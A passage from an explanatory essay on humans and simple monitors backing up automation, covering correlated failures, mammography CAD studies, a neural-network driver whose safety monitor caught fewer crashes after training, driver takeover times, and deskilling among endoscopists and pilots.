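The doctor's chance of missing a particular tumour doesn't depend on whether the machine found it. He misses half of the hard ones either way. But about three-quarters of the machine's misses are hard tumours, so he misses 37% of the tumours the machine missed. If a hospital measured his miss rate on ordinary scans and used it as the miss probability, m, it would put m at 6.8%.

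Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula for two separate looks at the same case:

P(both miss) = average(p) × average(q) + cov(p, q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the machine and the person miss a given case. The covariance, cov(p, q), measures how far p and q rise and fall together from case to case. It is positive if the cases that are harder for one tend to be harder for the other. In the example it is about 0.021, more than four times the product of the averages.

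The formula comes from research on software, where engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program so that one version can cover for the bugs in another. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains a result that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. If some inputs are harder to handle than others, the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate. In a small invented example, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

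In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. A backup that finds the same cases hard can therefore still improve reliability, though by less than an independent one would.

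The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the machine struggles with one tenth of tumours and the doctor with a different tenth. Each still misses 6.8% on average, but both miss the same tumour only 0.23% of the time, half the rate expected if their failures were independent. Strigini and colleagues point out that a tool that is especially good at detecting the cancers people find difficult could be very useful even if it is much worse at detecting most others. Littlewood and colleagues, writing about software, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application without measuring it.

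### When the person sees the machine's output

The covariance formula works only if the machine's result on a case doesn't change the person's chance of missing it. Strigini and colleagues studied a tool that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) for the specialists who read them. Readers were supposed to examine the films first and then look at the marks. If they did, the formula would describe how often a reader overlooks a cancer that the tool also fails to mark, although the reader could still misjudge a spot that he had noticed or the tool had marked. But nobody can be sure that readers keep to this order, or that noticing and judging are separate steps in their minds.

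Strigini and colleagues therefore prefer a model that allows the tool to influence the reader in any way:

P(reader fails) = P(tool fails) × P(reader fails | tool fails) + P(tool succeeds) × P(reader fails | tool succeeds),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first product is λ × m, counted per case instead of per hour. The second covers cases where the tool was right but the reader still got it wrong, so it plays much the same part as h, the harm that a supervisor causes when the automation would have coped.

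All these probabilities differ between easy and difficult cases. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures of a realistic size, only for patients with cancer.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it if the tool does | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it if the tool marks it | 14% | 40% |

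With these figures, readers who use the tool miss 18.9% of cancers. Suppose the designers can make the tool fail a tenth as often on either the easy cancers or the difficult ones. Improving it on the easy ones removes 55% of the tool's misses but lowers the readers' miss rate only to 18.7%. Improving it on the difficult ones removes 35% of the tool's misses and lowers the readers' miss rate to 17.1%, a reduction eight times as large.

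This is because readers hardly need the tool for easy cancers. They miss 18% of these without a correct mark and 14% with one, a difference of 4 percentage points. For difficult cancers the difference is 50 points. Strigini and colleagues call this difference the *importance index*, and advise designers to work on reasonably common kinds of case where it is high.

The index can be high even if the marks don't help the reader. The difficult class might contain some cancers that both the tool and the reader usually find and others that both usually miss. A reader who ignored the marks would then still do better on the cancers the tool found than on those it missed, but improving the tool would not help him.

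These figures imply that readers would miss 16.6% of cancers even with a perfect tool, because they sometimes dismiss a cancer that the tool has marked. To lower that rate, a hospital would have to change how its readers judge what they see.

Results from a trial need adjusting for the same reason. If 20% of the cancers in a trial are difficult, instead of 10%, readers will miss 23.5% of them with the same tool and skill. A hospital can correct for this by weighting the miss rate for each class of cancer by how common that class is in practice, but only if the trial recorded the classes separately and readers behave the same way in the trial and in practice.

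### Cancers that a computer left unmarked

Using the model requires an estimate of how often people fail when the machine has failed, but ordinary trials provide few such cases. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the marking tool R2 ImageChecker, and the results showed no significant difference on average. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the tool had failed to mark correctly.

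Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. They chose the cases so that the tool had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, placing no marks on 9 and marking only the wrong places on 11. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial examined the cases with the tool's marks and decided which patients to recall for further tests.

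Readers using the tool recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial. The researchers had not expected this and could not tell whether the tool had misled the readers or the cases were just very hard. To find out, they gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the tool. The table gives the share of right decisions for patients with cancer.

| What the tool had done | Readers with the tool | Readers without the tool |
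|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Left the images unmarked | 21% | 46% |

The readers without the tool found 90% of the cancers it had marked but only 46% of those on images it had left unmarked. They never saw its marks, so this gap comes from some cancers being harder for both the tool and the readers. The readers with the tool did much worse on the unmarked cancers than those without it, which suggests that the missing marks misled them. Their m for unmarked cancers was 79%. If the two groups were comparable, 54 points of that came from the difficulty of the cases and 25 from the tool's influence.

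The groups may not have been comparable. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers at random. Everyone who used the tool had taken part in the earlier trial, but only 11 of the 19 others had. The readers without the tool did 9 points better on cancers that the tool had marked, even though the marks should have helped the other group. They also recalled slightly more of the healthy women, 14% instead of 10%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the first suggests that part of the 25-point gap could exist because the readers without the tool were more skilled or more willing to recall patients.

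Some of the cancers may have been impossible to find. Six experienced readers reviewed the images again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their comments to classify six cancers as probably undetectable. When those cancers were excluded, readers made the right decision on 33% of unmarked cancers with the tool and 54% without it. The gap shrank only from 25 points to 21, so undetectable cancers don't explain most of it.

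The mix of cases was also unusual. Half the patients had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% of women who attend screening. The tool missed two-thirds of the cancers, although it had caught about 90% in an earlier evaluation. Nobody told the readers that it would perform worse this time, and four of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before. Readers who met this many failures in daily work might learn to distrust the tool. The study is therefore better evidence of how a trusted tool's failure can mislead people than of how many cancers they would miss in a real clinic.

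Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the missing marks could have caused errors in two ways. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or they may have noticed a suspicious spot and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it. The manufacturer intended the tool to draw attention to spots, not to show that unmarked spots were harmless. But it placed about two marks on an average case, most of them on harmless features, so an image with no marks was informative. It may even be sensible for readers to find the absence of marks reassuring, although this makes them less likely to catch the tool's errors.

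### Shared difficulty in the original trial and in newer AI

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data from the original trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers had missed it without the tool. The tool correctly marked 82% of the 45 easy cancers and 27% of the 15 difficult ones.

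We can estimate from these figures how often the tool and a reader working without it would both miss a cancer. Multiplying their average miss rates gives about 8%, but doing the calculation separately for easy and difficult cancers, then combining the results, gives about 14%. The true figure could be higher, because cancers also vary in difficulty within each group.

Povyakalo and colleagues also found that the tool raised the detection of easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered the detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. The trial's average of no effect could therefore combine a small benefit with a larger harm. The harm is less certain, because it rests on about 90 pairs of decisions and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. Deferring to the tool, which was usually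 wrong about difficult cancers, may have hurt the best readers most because they were the most likely to find those cancers without it.

Newer AI is much better at finding cancers that people miss. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers from an Australian screening programme where two radiologists read every mammogram. The models found 83% and 80% of the cancers that both radiologists had missed, and 90% and 87% of those they had caught. The missed cancers were still harder for the AI, but the gap was far smaller than with the old tool. However, experts could see all of the missed cancers in hindsight and thought the radiologists should have acted on them. The gap would probably be larger if the comparison included cancers that nobody could see.

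Cancers that leave no trace in a screening image are not rare, and adding another reader, human or machine, can do little to catch them. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a 2026 study, examined 46 cancers found between screenings. Radiologists who reviewed the earlier images judged that 41% of these cancers had shown no sign. An AI model marked the right place in 35% of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 24%.

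Better AI can still mislead its supervisors. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. At least six weeks later, the radiologists read the same mammograms again with an AI's assessment. The second time, they found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found, so their detection rate fell from 81% to 75%. Differences between groups might explain the older study's result, but they cannot explain this one, because the same people read the same images both times.

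But the radiologists also cleared far more healthy women, 86% instead of 67%. The developers had set the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it led the radiologists to recall fewer women in general. This spared 71 healthy women a recall but also caused some of the missed cancers. That trade-off might be worthwhile in a real screening programme, where healthy women vastly outnumber those with cancer.

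In an experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong themselves, so the errors did not depend on which mammograms are difficult for a real machine. The first ten suggestions were all right. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. Wrong suggestions can therefore have a large influence even without shared difficulty, at least when the first ten have all been right.

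Other results are more favourable. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared radiologists who gave a second opinion after either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI's first opinions included more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (81%) than with a colleague (85%). *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) tested three ways of using AI, and all three improved readers' overall accuracy. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it rose from 83 to between 84 and 88. So a person can do better on average with an AI than alone, even though m is much higher than the person's usual error rate.

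### Why better automation can leave harder failures

Shared difficulty also affects what happens when the automation improves. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year, and 90 of those failures are easy for the supervisor to catch and 10 are hard. The supervisor misses 5% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so 9.5 failures a year go uncaught. The developers then fix nine-tenths of the easy failures but none of the hard ones.

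| | Easy failures | Hard failures | All failures | Missed failures | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 90 | 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| Easy failures reduced | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.45 | 29% |
| Easy failures reduced, hard ones increased | 9 | 22 | 31 | 11.45 | 37% |

The machine now fails 5.3 times less often, but missed failures are only 1.7 times less frequent. The miss probability m has tripled, although the supervisor is as attentive and skilled as before, because the mix of failures he has to catch has changed. Nothing else has changed, so this is a *selection effect*. The response exponent here is about 0.67.

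If the update also raises the number of hard failures from 10 to 22, as in the last row, the machine still fails about a third as often as it did originally, but missed failures rise by a fifth and the exponent is 1.16. This might happen with a car if new software took junctions faster and more smoothly, perhaps making fewer mistakes there but giving the driver less time to correct them.

The invented mammography figures show the same effect. When the tool improves on easy cancers, m rises from 46% to 80%, even though readers treat each kind of cancer as before. When it improves on difficult cancers instead, m falls to 22%. Selection can therefore help or harm, depending on which failures the developers remove.

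Complacency, unlike selection, depends on the supervisor noticing the machine's record and responding to it. Strigini and colleagues doubt that mammogram readers would notice a modest improvement in the tool, because cancers are rare in screening and the tool misses only a few of them. Selection would raise m even if they didn't notice, and neither warnings about over-reliance nor a bonus for attention would reverse it. But if the supervisor misses half of the hardest failures, selection alone can't push m above 50%.

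Most of the laboratory experiments on monitoring leave out selection, because the same gauges fail in the same way whether the automation is reliable or not. Their exponents of about 0.4 may therefore be too low for real products, where an update can change which kinds of failure occur as well as how many. A company could tell the two effects apart by recording m separately for each kind of failure. If m rises overall but stays constant within each kind, the cause is selection.

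*Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) works out the general theory for a main program and a second program that checks it. Engineers often quote the checker's *coverage* (1 − m), the share of the main program's failures that it catches. Popov and Strigini argue that coverage describes the pair of programs and has no meaning for the checker alone. In principle, changing the main program could give the same checker any coverage from 0 to 1.

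They also identify when an improvement is certain to make the whole system safer. The new version must correctly handle every input that the old one did, plus some that the old one failed on. The update in the last row of the table doesn't meet this condition because it introduces new failures. A bug fix that creates another bug doesn't meet it either. If the checker caught the old bug but can't catch the new one, the system becomes less safe even if the main program fails less often.

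### A safety monitor that caught less as the driver improved

The condition is hard to meet with machine learning, because further training can change how a system behaves everywhere. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this effect in a simulated car driven by a neural network. A separate program, the safety monitor, used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake in an emergency. The monitor contained no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. Unlike a person, it could not get bored or come to trust the network, so any change in its coverage had to come from the situations the network created.

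The researchers saved the network at five stages of training. Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips through a city, with four levels of traffic, until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed every trip and allowed the monitor to brake in the last two seconds before each crash, to count how many of those crashes it would have prevented. The table gives the results with twice the normal number of vehicles.

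| Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when each ran alone, but 18% more often when each ran with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network had learned to avoid many of the dangerous situations in which the monitor used to help, and that a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. The response exponent between these versions was about 1.6.

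The pattern was similar at the other traffic levels, though in the lightest traffic the two versions had almost equal crash rates with the monitor, at 0.120 and 0.125 per kilometre. Averaged over all four levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre with version 2 to 0.174 with version 5. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes with both versions would have predicted 0.107 for version 5, which is 39% too low.

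The car became safer over training as a whole. Version 5 with the monitor crashed less often than versions 1, 3 and 4 at every traffic level, and only version 2 did better. The exponent from version 1 to version 5 in the table is about 0.5, so comparing only those two would hide the rise in crashes after version 2.

Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that real cars behave like this. Even the best version of the network, driving alone in the lightest traffic, crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres. They trained only one series of networks, so they cannot say how often further training would have this effect, and their simulation left out crashes caused by unnecessary emergency braking. They call the result a proof of existence, and it shows that we cannot assume a safer driver makes a safer car.

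Each update to the network can change the monitor's coverage, so Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to reassess the two together every time. Engineers would like to measure coverage only once, in simulation, and multiply the monitor's miss rate by the crash rate of each new version of the network, because this would take far less driving than measuring how often the whole car crashes.

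A change to the vehicle can also make a monitor outdated. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) describes a simulated vehicle with a safety program, called a shield, that overrides unsafe commands. When the vehicle became heavier or its brakes weaker, the old shield failed to prevent some collisions. Updating the shield's figures eliminated the collisions, although the shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

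A human supervisor's knowledge is harder to update than software. A company can tell drivers that new software fails less often, but drivers also need to know which failures remain and how to recognise them.

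## Taking over in time and with enough skill

A driver who knows which failures to expect and sees one coming still has to brake or steer before the car hits something. He may have too little time, or he may wait too long for the car to react. Even if he acts in time, he may do it badly because he has hardly driven by hand for years.

### Time needed and time available

*Takeover time* runs from the event that calls for action, such as a warning or an obstacle coming into view, until the supervisor brakes or steers. The *time budget* runs from the same event until the supervisor can no longer prevent harm. If the takeover time is longer than the time budget, the supervisor acts too late to prevent harm.

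Takeover times vary a lot, so their average says little about how often people are too late. As an invented example, suppose that a car's drivers have a median takeover time of 3 seconds, and that the logarithm of the takeover time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. This *lognormal* distribution has a long tail of slow responses. With b seconds available, the share of takeovers that come too late is

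1 − Φ(ln(b/3)/0.5),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. For b = 5, x is 1.02 and about 15% of takeovers are too late. For b = 8, about 2.5% are.

Now suppose that the car becomes more reliable, its drivers pay less attention, and their median takeover time rises to 4.5 seconds.

| Time available | Too late with a median of 3 seconds | Too late with a median of 4.5 seconds |
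|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 15% | 42% |
| 8 seconds | 2.5% | 12% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 5.5% |

More time always helps, but it makes the share of late takeovers more sensitive to slower reactions. The same slowing raises that share 2.7-fold when drivers have 5 seconds and almost sevenfold when they have 10. If drivers reacted this much more slowly because failures had become ten times rarer, lateness alone would give a response exponent of 0.43 with 5 seconds and 0.84 with 10. Total risk would still fall, but by much less than tenfold.

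Slow takeovers can also become more common while the median stays at 3 seconds. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of takeover time rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of takeovers that miss an 8-second limit rises from 2.5% to 8%. Drivers who don't respond at all make up a larger share of the misses when the time limit is long. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the share that misses a 10-second limit rises from 0.8% to 1.8% if one driver in a hundred is asleep.

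### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times in the experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In the 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was about 12% higher than the median. If takeover times are lognormal, their logarithm therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.48, so the 0.5 in the example is realistic.

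Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, the mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds with a budget of 7, so drivers used almost half of the extra four seconds. They may use this time well, for instance by checking the mirrors. But the table overstates the benefit of a longer budget, because it keeps the median takeover time fixed when the budget grows from 5 seconds to 8, and real drivers would probably take longer.

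Drivers took over 1.33 seconds more slowly when holding a phone or tablet, in experiments that directly compared driving with and without one. A statistical model that allowed for other differences between studies put the delay at about 0.6 seconds. Either delay could matter in reliable cars, because drivers who trust the car are more likely to pick up a phone.

People also took over about one second faster the second time than the first. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of their results come from drivers who had just practised. A driver who has gone two years without a failure is closer to someone taking over for the first time. If his median takeover time is 4 seconds rather than 3, he misses a 5-second limit 33% of the time rather than 15%.

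Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget. Crashes depend on the slowest responses, which average response times don't show, and those averages exclude people who never responded. A quick response may also be a bad one, since drivers under pressure sometimes brake or swerve too hard. Only five of the studies used a real car, and drivers in a simulator may feel less need to hurry.

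Other analyses agree on some of these influences but not others. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) likewise found, in 753 simulated takeovers, that the time budget and repetition mattered a great deal, but it found that what drivers had been doing beforehand made little difference. A newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, found that takeover alerts shortened takeover time by about 65%. It also found faster takeovers in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they had to consider other vehicles.

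An alert helps most when drivers would otherwise have to notice the failure on their own. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator experiment with 72 volunteers. The automated car followed another at a safe distance for two to four minutes, then began to follow it too closely. In half of the drives, when a collision was less than five seconds away, a message told the driver to brake. In the other half, there was no warning. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports that the probability of a collision was 6% with warnings and up to 52% without them.

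These drivers were much better prepared than a car's owner would be, because they had practised responding to a warning shortly beforehand and met the same failure in each of four drives of about five minutes. Before the experiment, 90% of the 50 people whose data the researchers kept had agreed, at least slightly, that they trusted themselves to resume control if needed. The 52% doesn't measure m exactly. The car tried to keep its shortened distance if nobody intervened, so some drivers may have crashed because of the way they took over.

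### Watching the road without acting

A driver can look straight at an obstacle and not brake because he expects the car to brake. Researchers at Volvo Cars found this in three test-track experiments with 106 of the company's employees, none of whom helped develop automated driving. Each participant sat behind the wheel of a car that steered itself and followed a lead car at about 70 km/h. After half an hour, the lead car swerved around an obstacle about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it. The obstacle was either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

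In the first experiment, 30 people were supposed to supervise the car but got no reminders if they looked away. The car braked by itself two seconds before reaching the inflatable car, and only one person had started steering by then. More than a third of the participants had taken their eyes off the road for over eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, with 76 people, the car did not brake for the obstacle, but it warned drivers who looked away for too long. The 60 people in the last experiment also had half an hour of training, in which they were told explicitly that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of them also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders improved attention, and from 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in these two experiments looked at the road 93% of the time.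 Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle. Among the trained drivers, 9 of the 30 who got hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't.

Most of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. A driver who is looking at the road can see that something is in the way, but he also has to decide whether he or the car will deal with it. These drivers had just watched the car drive almost without error for half an hour. If a driver waits to see whether the car will brake and it doesn't, he has little time left to brake himself. At 70 km/h, the car travels 19 metres in each second he waits, and if he had three seconds to respond, he has lost a third of them. In terms of the stages of a miss, he has noticed the danger but misjudged what it requires of him, and a camera that tracks his eyes can't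 detect that mistake.

Attention still mattered in the last experiment, where 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Drivers who crashed also reported more trust in the car, averaging 6.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for the others. But they gave these ratings after the crash, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing.

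The experiments had no group that drove by hand, so they can't show how many of the 21 would have hit the obstacle without automation. Participants also knew they were on a test track with researchers in the car. Some said hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had deliberately not intervened. The share of drivers who crash could therefore be lower on a real road. It could also be higher, because real drivers may have had months of good experience with their car instead of half an hour.

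The researchers did not vary how reliable the car was, so their results give no response exponent. The results do suggest that one failure is not enough to prepare a driver for a different one. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift. Five of the 16 (31%) later hit the bag, about the same as the 27% in the last experiment, where the car had not drifted.

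### Doing the task by hand

A supervisor may respond in time but lack the skill to take over safely. In 2009 the automatic flight system of Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings over the Atlantic and handed control to the crew. The aircraft then stalled and crashed. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes this as a case of skills declining because of automation, and quotes the accident report, which listed the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude as a contributing cause. The crew may never have had this skill, which is slightly different from losing it. Automation makes both problems possible, because an airline can operate for years without needing its pilots to fly by hand at that height.

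To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the machine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it on some days and switched it off on others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

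The miss probability m cannot be calculated from these detection rates, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. But if the share of patients with adenomas stayed the same, the doctors found about a fifth fewer of them. If they had originally found 80% of these patients, they would now find only 63%, and m would rise from 20% to 37%. The doctors could see whether the tool was on, so they were not simply waiting for it to mark something.

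The study has serious limits, most of which Budzyń and colleagues list themselves. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that fatigue or lack of time could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

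The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It was largest in the two centres with the highest initial rates. If those rates were high by chance, they might have fallen somewhat anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

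In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of unaided skill can be acceptable. If a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They call this *skill reallocation*, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. A doctor acting as backup needs those abilities, though, because he has to act when the machine has failed. Three of the study's researchers, replying to this and other letters, call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for more rigorous trials.

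A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool and 27.2% after it was taken away. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this increase almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

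Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish study also counted small adenomas, which the Norwegian study did not, so a doctor who overlooked only small growths would have seemed worse only in the Polish study. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a modest loss, since experienced doctors' odds of detection could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24%.

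*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), written by the team that ran a third study, says that doctors' detection without AI did not decline while they were using AI for other patients. But the study ran for three years, so improvement with experience may have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI only in the Polish study. If the drop in that study was real, it looks more like a change in how the doctors searched than the loss of an ability they had built up over decades.

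### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues studied how this affects their ability to fly by hand in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different amounts of automation switched off. A table reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation gives the share of tasks in which pilots deviated significantly from their speed, altitude or course.

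*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". He and his colleagues think pilots may keep such skills only if they stay actively involved while the automation flies. A pilot acting as backup may therefore be able to hold the aircraft steady but not know where it is or what to do next.

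The study was small, and not all research supports its finding about hand control. In their reply, the Polish study's researchers cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. The finding about lost thinking skills has more support. Research from the 1970s also found that pilots' procedural memory and awareness of position declined after a few months without flying, while well-practised motor skills lasted longer.

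### Minutes of inattention and years without practice

Inattention can develop within minutes and pass quickly. The Volvo drivers looked away within half an hour, and an alarm can bring a driver's eyes back to the road almost at once. The failure rate, λ, affects inattention mainly by changing what the supervisor expects. If failures become rarer, he looks away more, picks up his phone or waits longer for the machine to act. He then takes longer to take over and handles a larger share of failures too late. This effect can stay small if the machine gives him plenty of warning, but if he has only three seconds, it can be large even when his driving skill hasn't declined.

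Skill fades more slowly, and an alarm does not restore it. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that health workers' skills in defibrillation and emergency airway care decline four to six months after training, and their skills in keyhole surgery after six to eight months. Skill in inserting a dialysis catheter does not decline until after a year. Most of these studies tested beginners or recent graduates, so people with decades of experience may keep their skills longer.

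A simple invented model shows how the loss of skill can link m to λ. Suppose that a supervisor gets practice only when the automation fails, and that each failure restores his skill completely. After that, his chance of handling the next failure well declines as exp(−t/τ), where t is the time since the last failure and τ sets how quickly skill fades. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the average probability that he mishandles one is

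1/(1 + λτ).

With τ equal to one year, the supervisor mishandles 8% of failures if they happen once a month, 50% if they happen once a year, and 91% if they happen once in ten years. The number of mishandled failures falls from 0.92 a year to 0.50 and then to 0.09. Making failures twelve times rarer, from monthly to yearly, therefore removes less than half of the harm, while the next tenfold improvement removes more than four-fifths of what is left. In this model, lost skill alone never makes total risk rise, but it can cancel most of the benefit of better automation while the supervisor still has skill to lose.

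Rarer failures erode a supervisor's skill less if he also practises at other times, as a driver does when he switches the automation off. But better automation may also reduce that practice, because people use it on more roads and for more of each journey. The supervisor's skill can then fade even faster than it would from rarer failures alone.

The slow effect is easy to overlook in the first years after a machine improves, because most supervisors have then done the job by hand. A company that measures m in those years may get a figure that is too low for people who learn the job later. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who look for the AI's marks will never learn to search the bowel systematically. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no sign of this after the AI was gone, but all of them had performed at least 100 examinations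 before they first used the AI.

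## One person backing up many machines

A supervisor whose skill fades between failures would get more practice if he looked after more machines. Saving on wages gives companies a stronger reason to assign him more. Suppose a driverless car needs help once in ten hours, for three minutes each time. A person who backs up only that car is busy for 0.5% of his shift. If the car comes to need help a tenth as often, he is busy for 0.05% of his shift, but his wages stay the same. Waymo told a US senator in a 2026 letter that its robotaxis' requests per mile have fallen, that it expects them to keep falling, and that staffing levels "will change accordingly".

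A person who backs up N machines meets failures at a rate of N × λ. With 50 of these cars, he gets five requests an hour, which should keep him in practice and expecting the next one. If N grows as fast as λ falls, this rate stays the same, so m need not rise just because each machine fails less often.

Frequent failures don't guarantee attention, though. The best alarm in Onnasch and colleagues' cockpit experiment failed six times an hour, and students still missed half of its failures. Those failures were silent, and the students had other tasks. Someone with 50 cars can't watch them all, so silent failures get past him. If s is the share of failures that are silent and mₐ is the share of announced failures that he misses, then

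m = s + (1 − s) × mₐ.

If a tenth of failures are silent and the supervisor misses 2% of the others, m, the share of all failures missed, is about 0.12. Handling every request perfectly would lower m only to 0.10. A company that moves the supervisor from the car to a control room therefore needs software that very rarely fails silently.

More machines may not prevent the prevalence effect either. For some requests, the supervisor only has to confirm the car's plan. If the plan is right 999 times in 1,000, hardly any of these requests contain an error, and he may start to approve everything. Adding cars brings him more errors per hour, but the share of requests that contain one stays the same.

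### A queue for one supervisor

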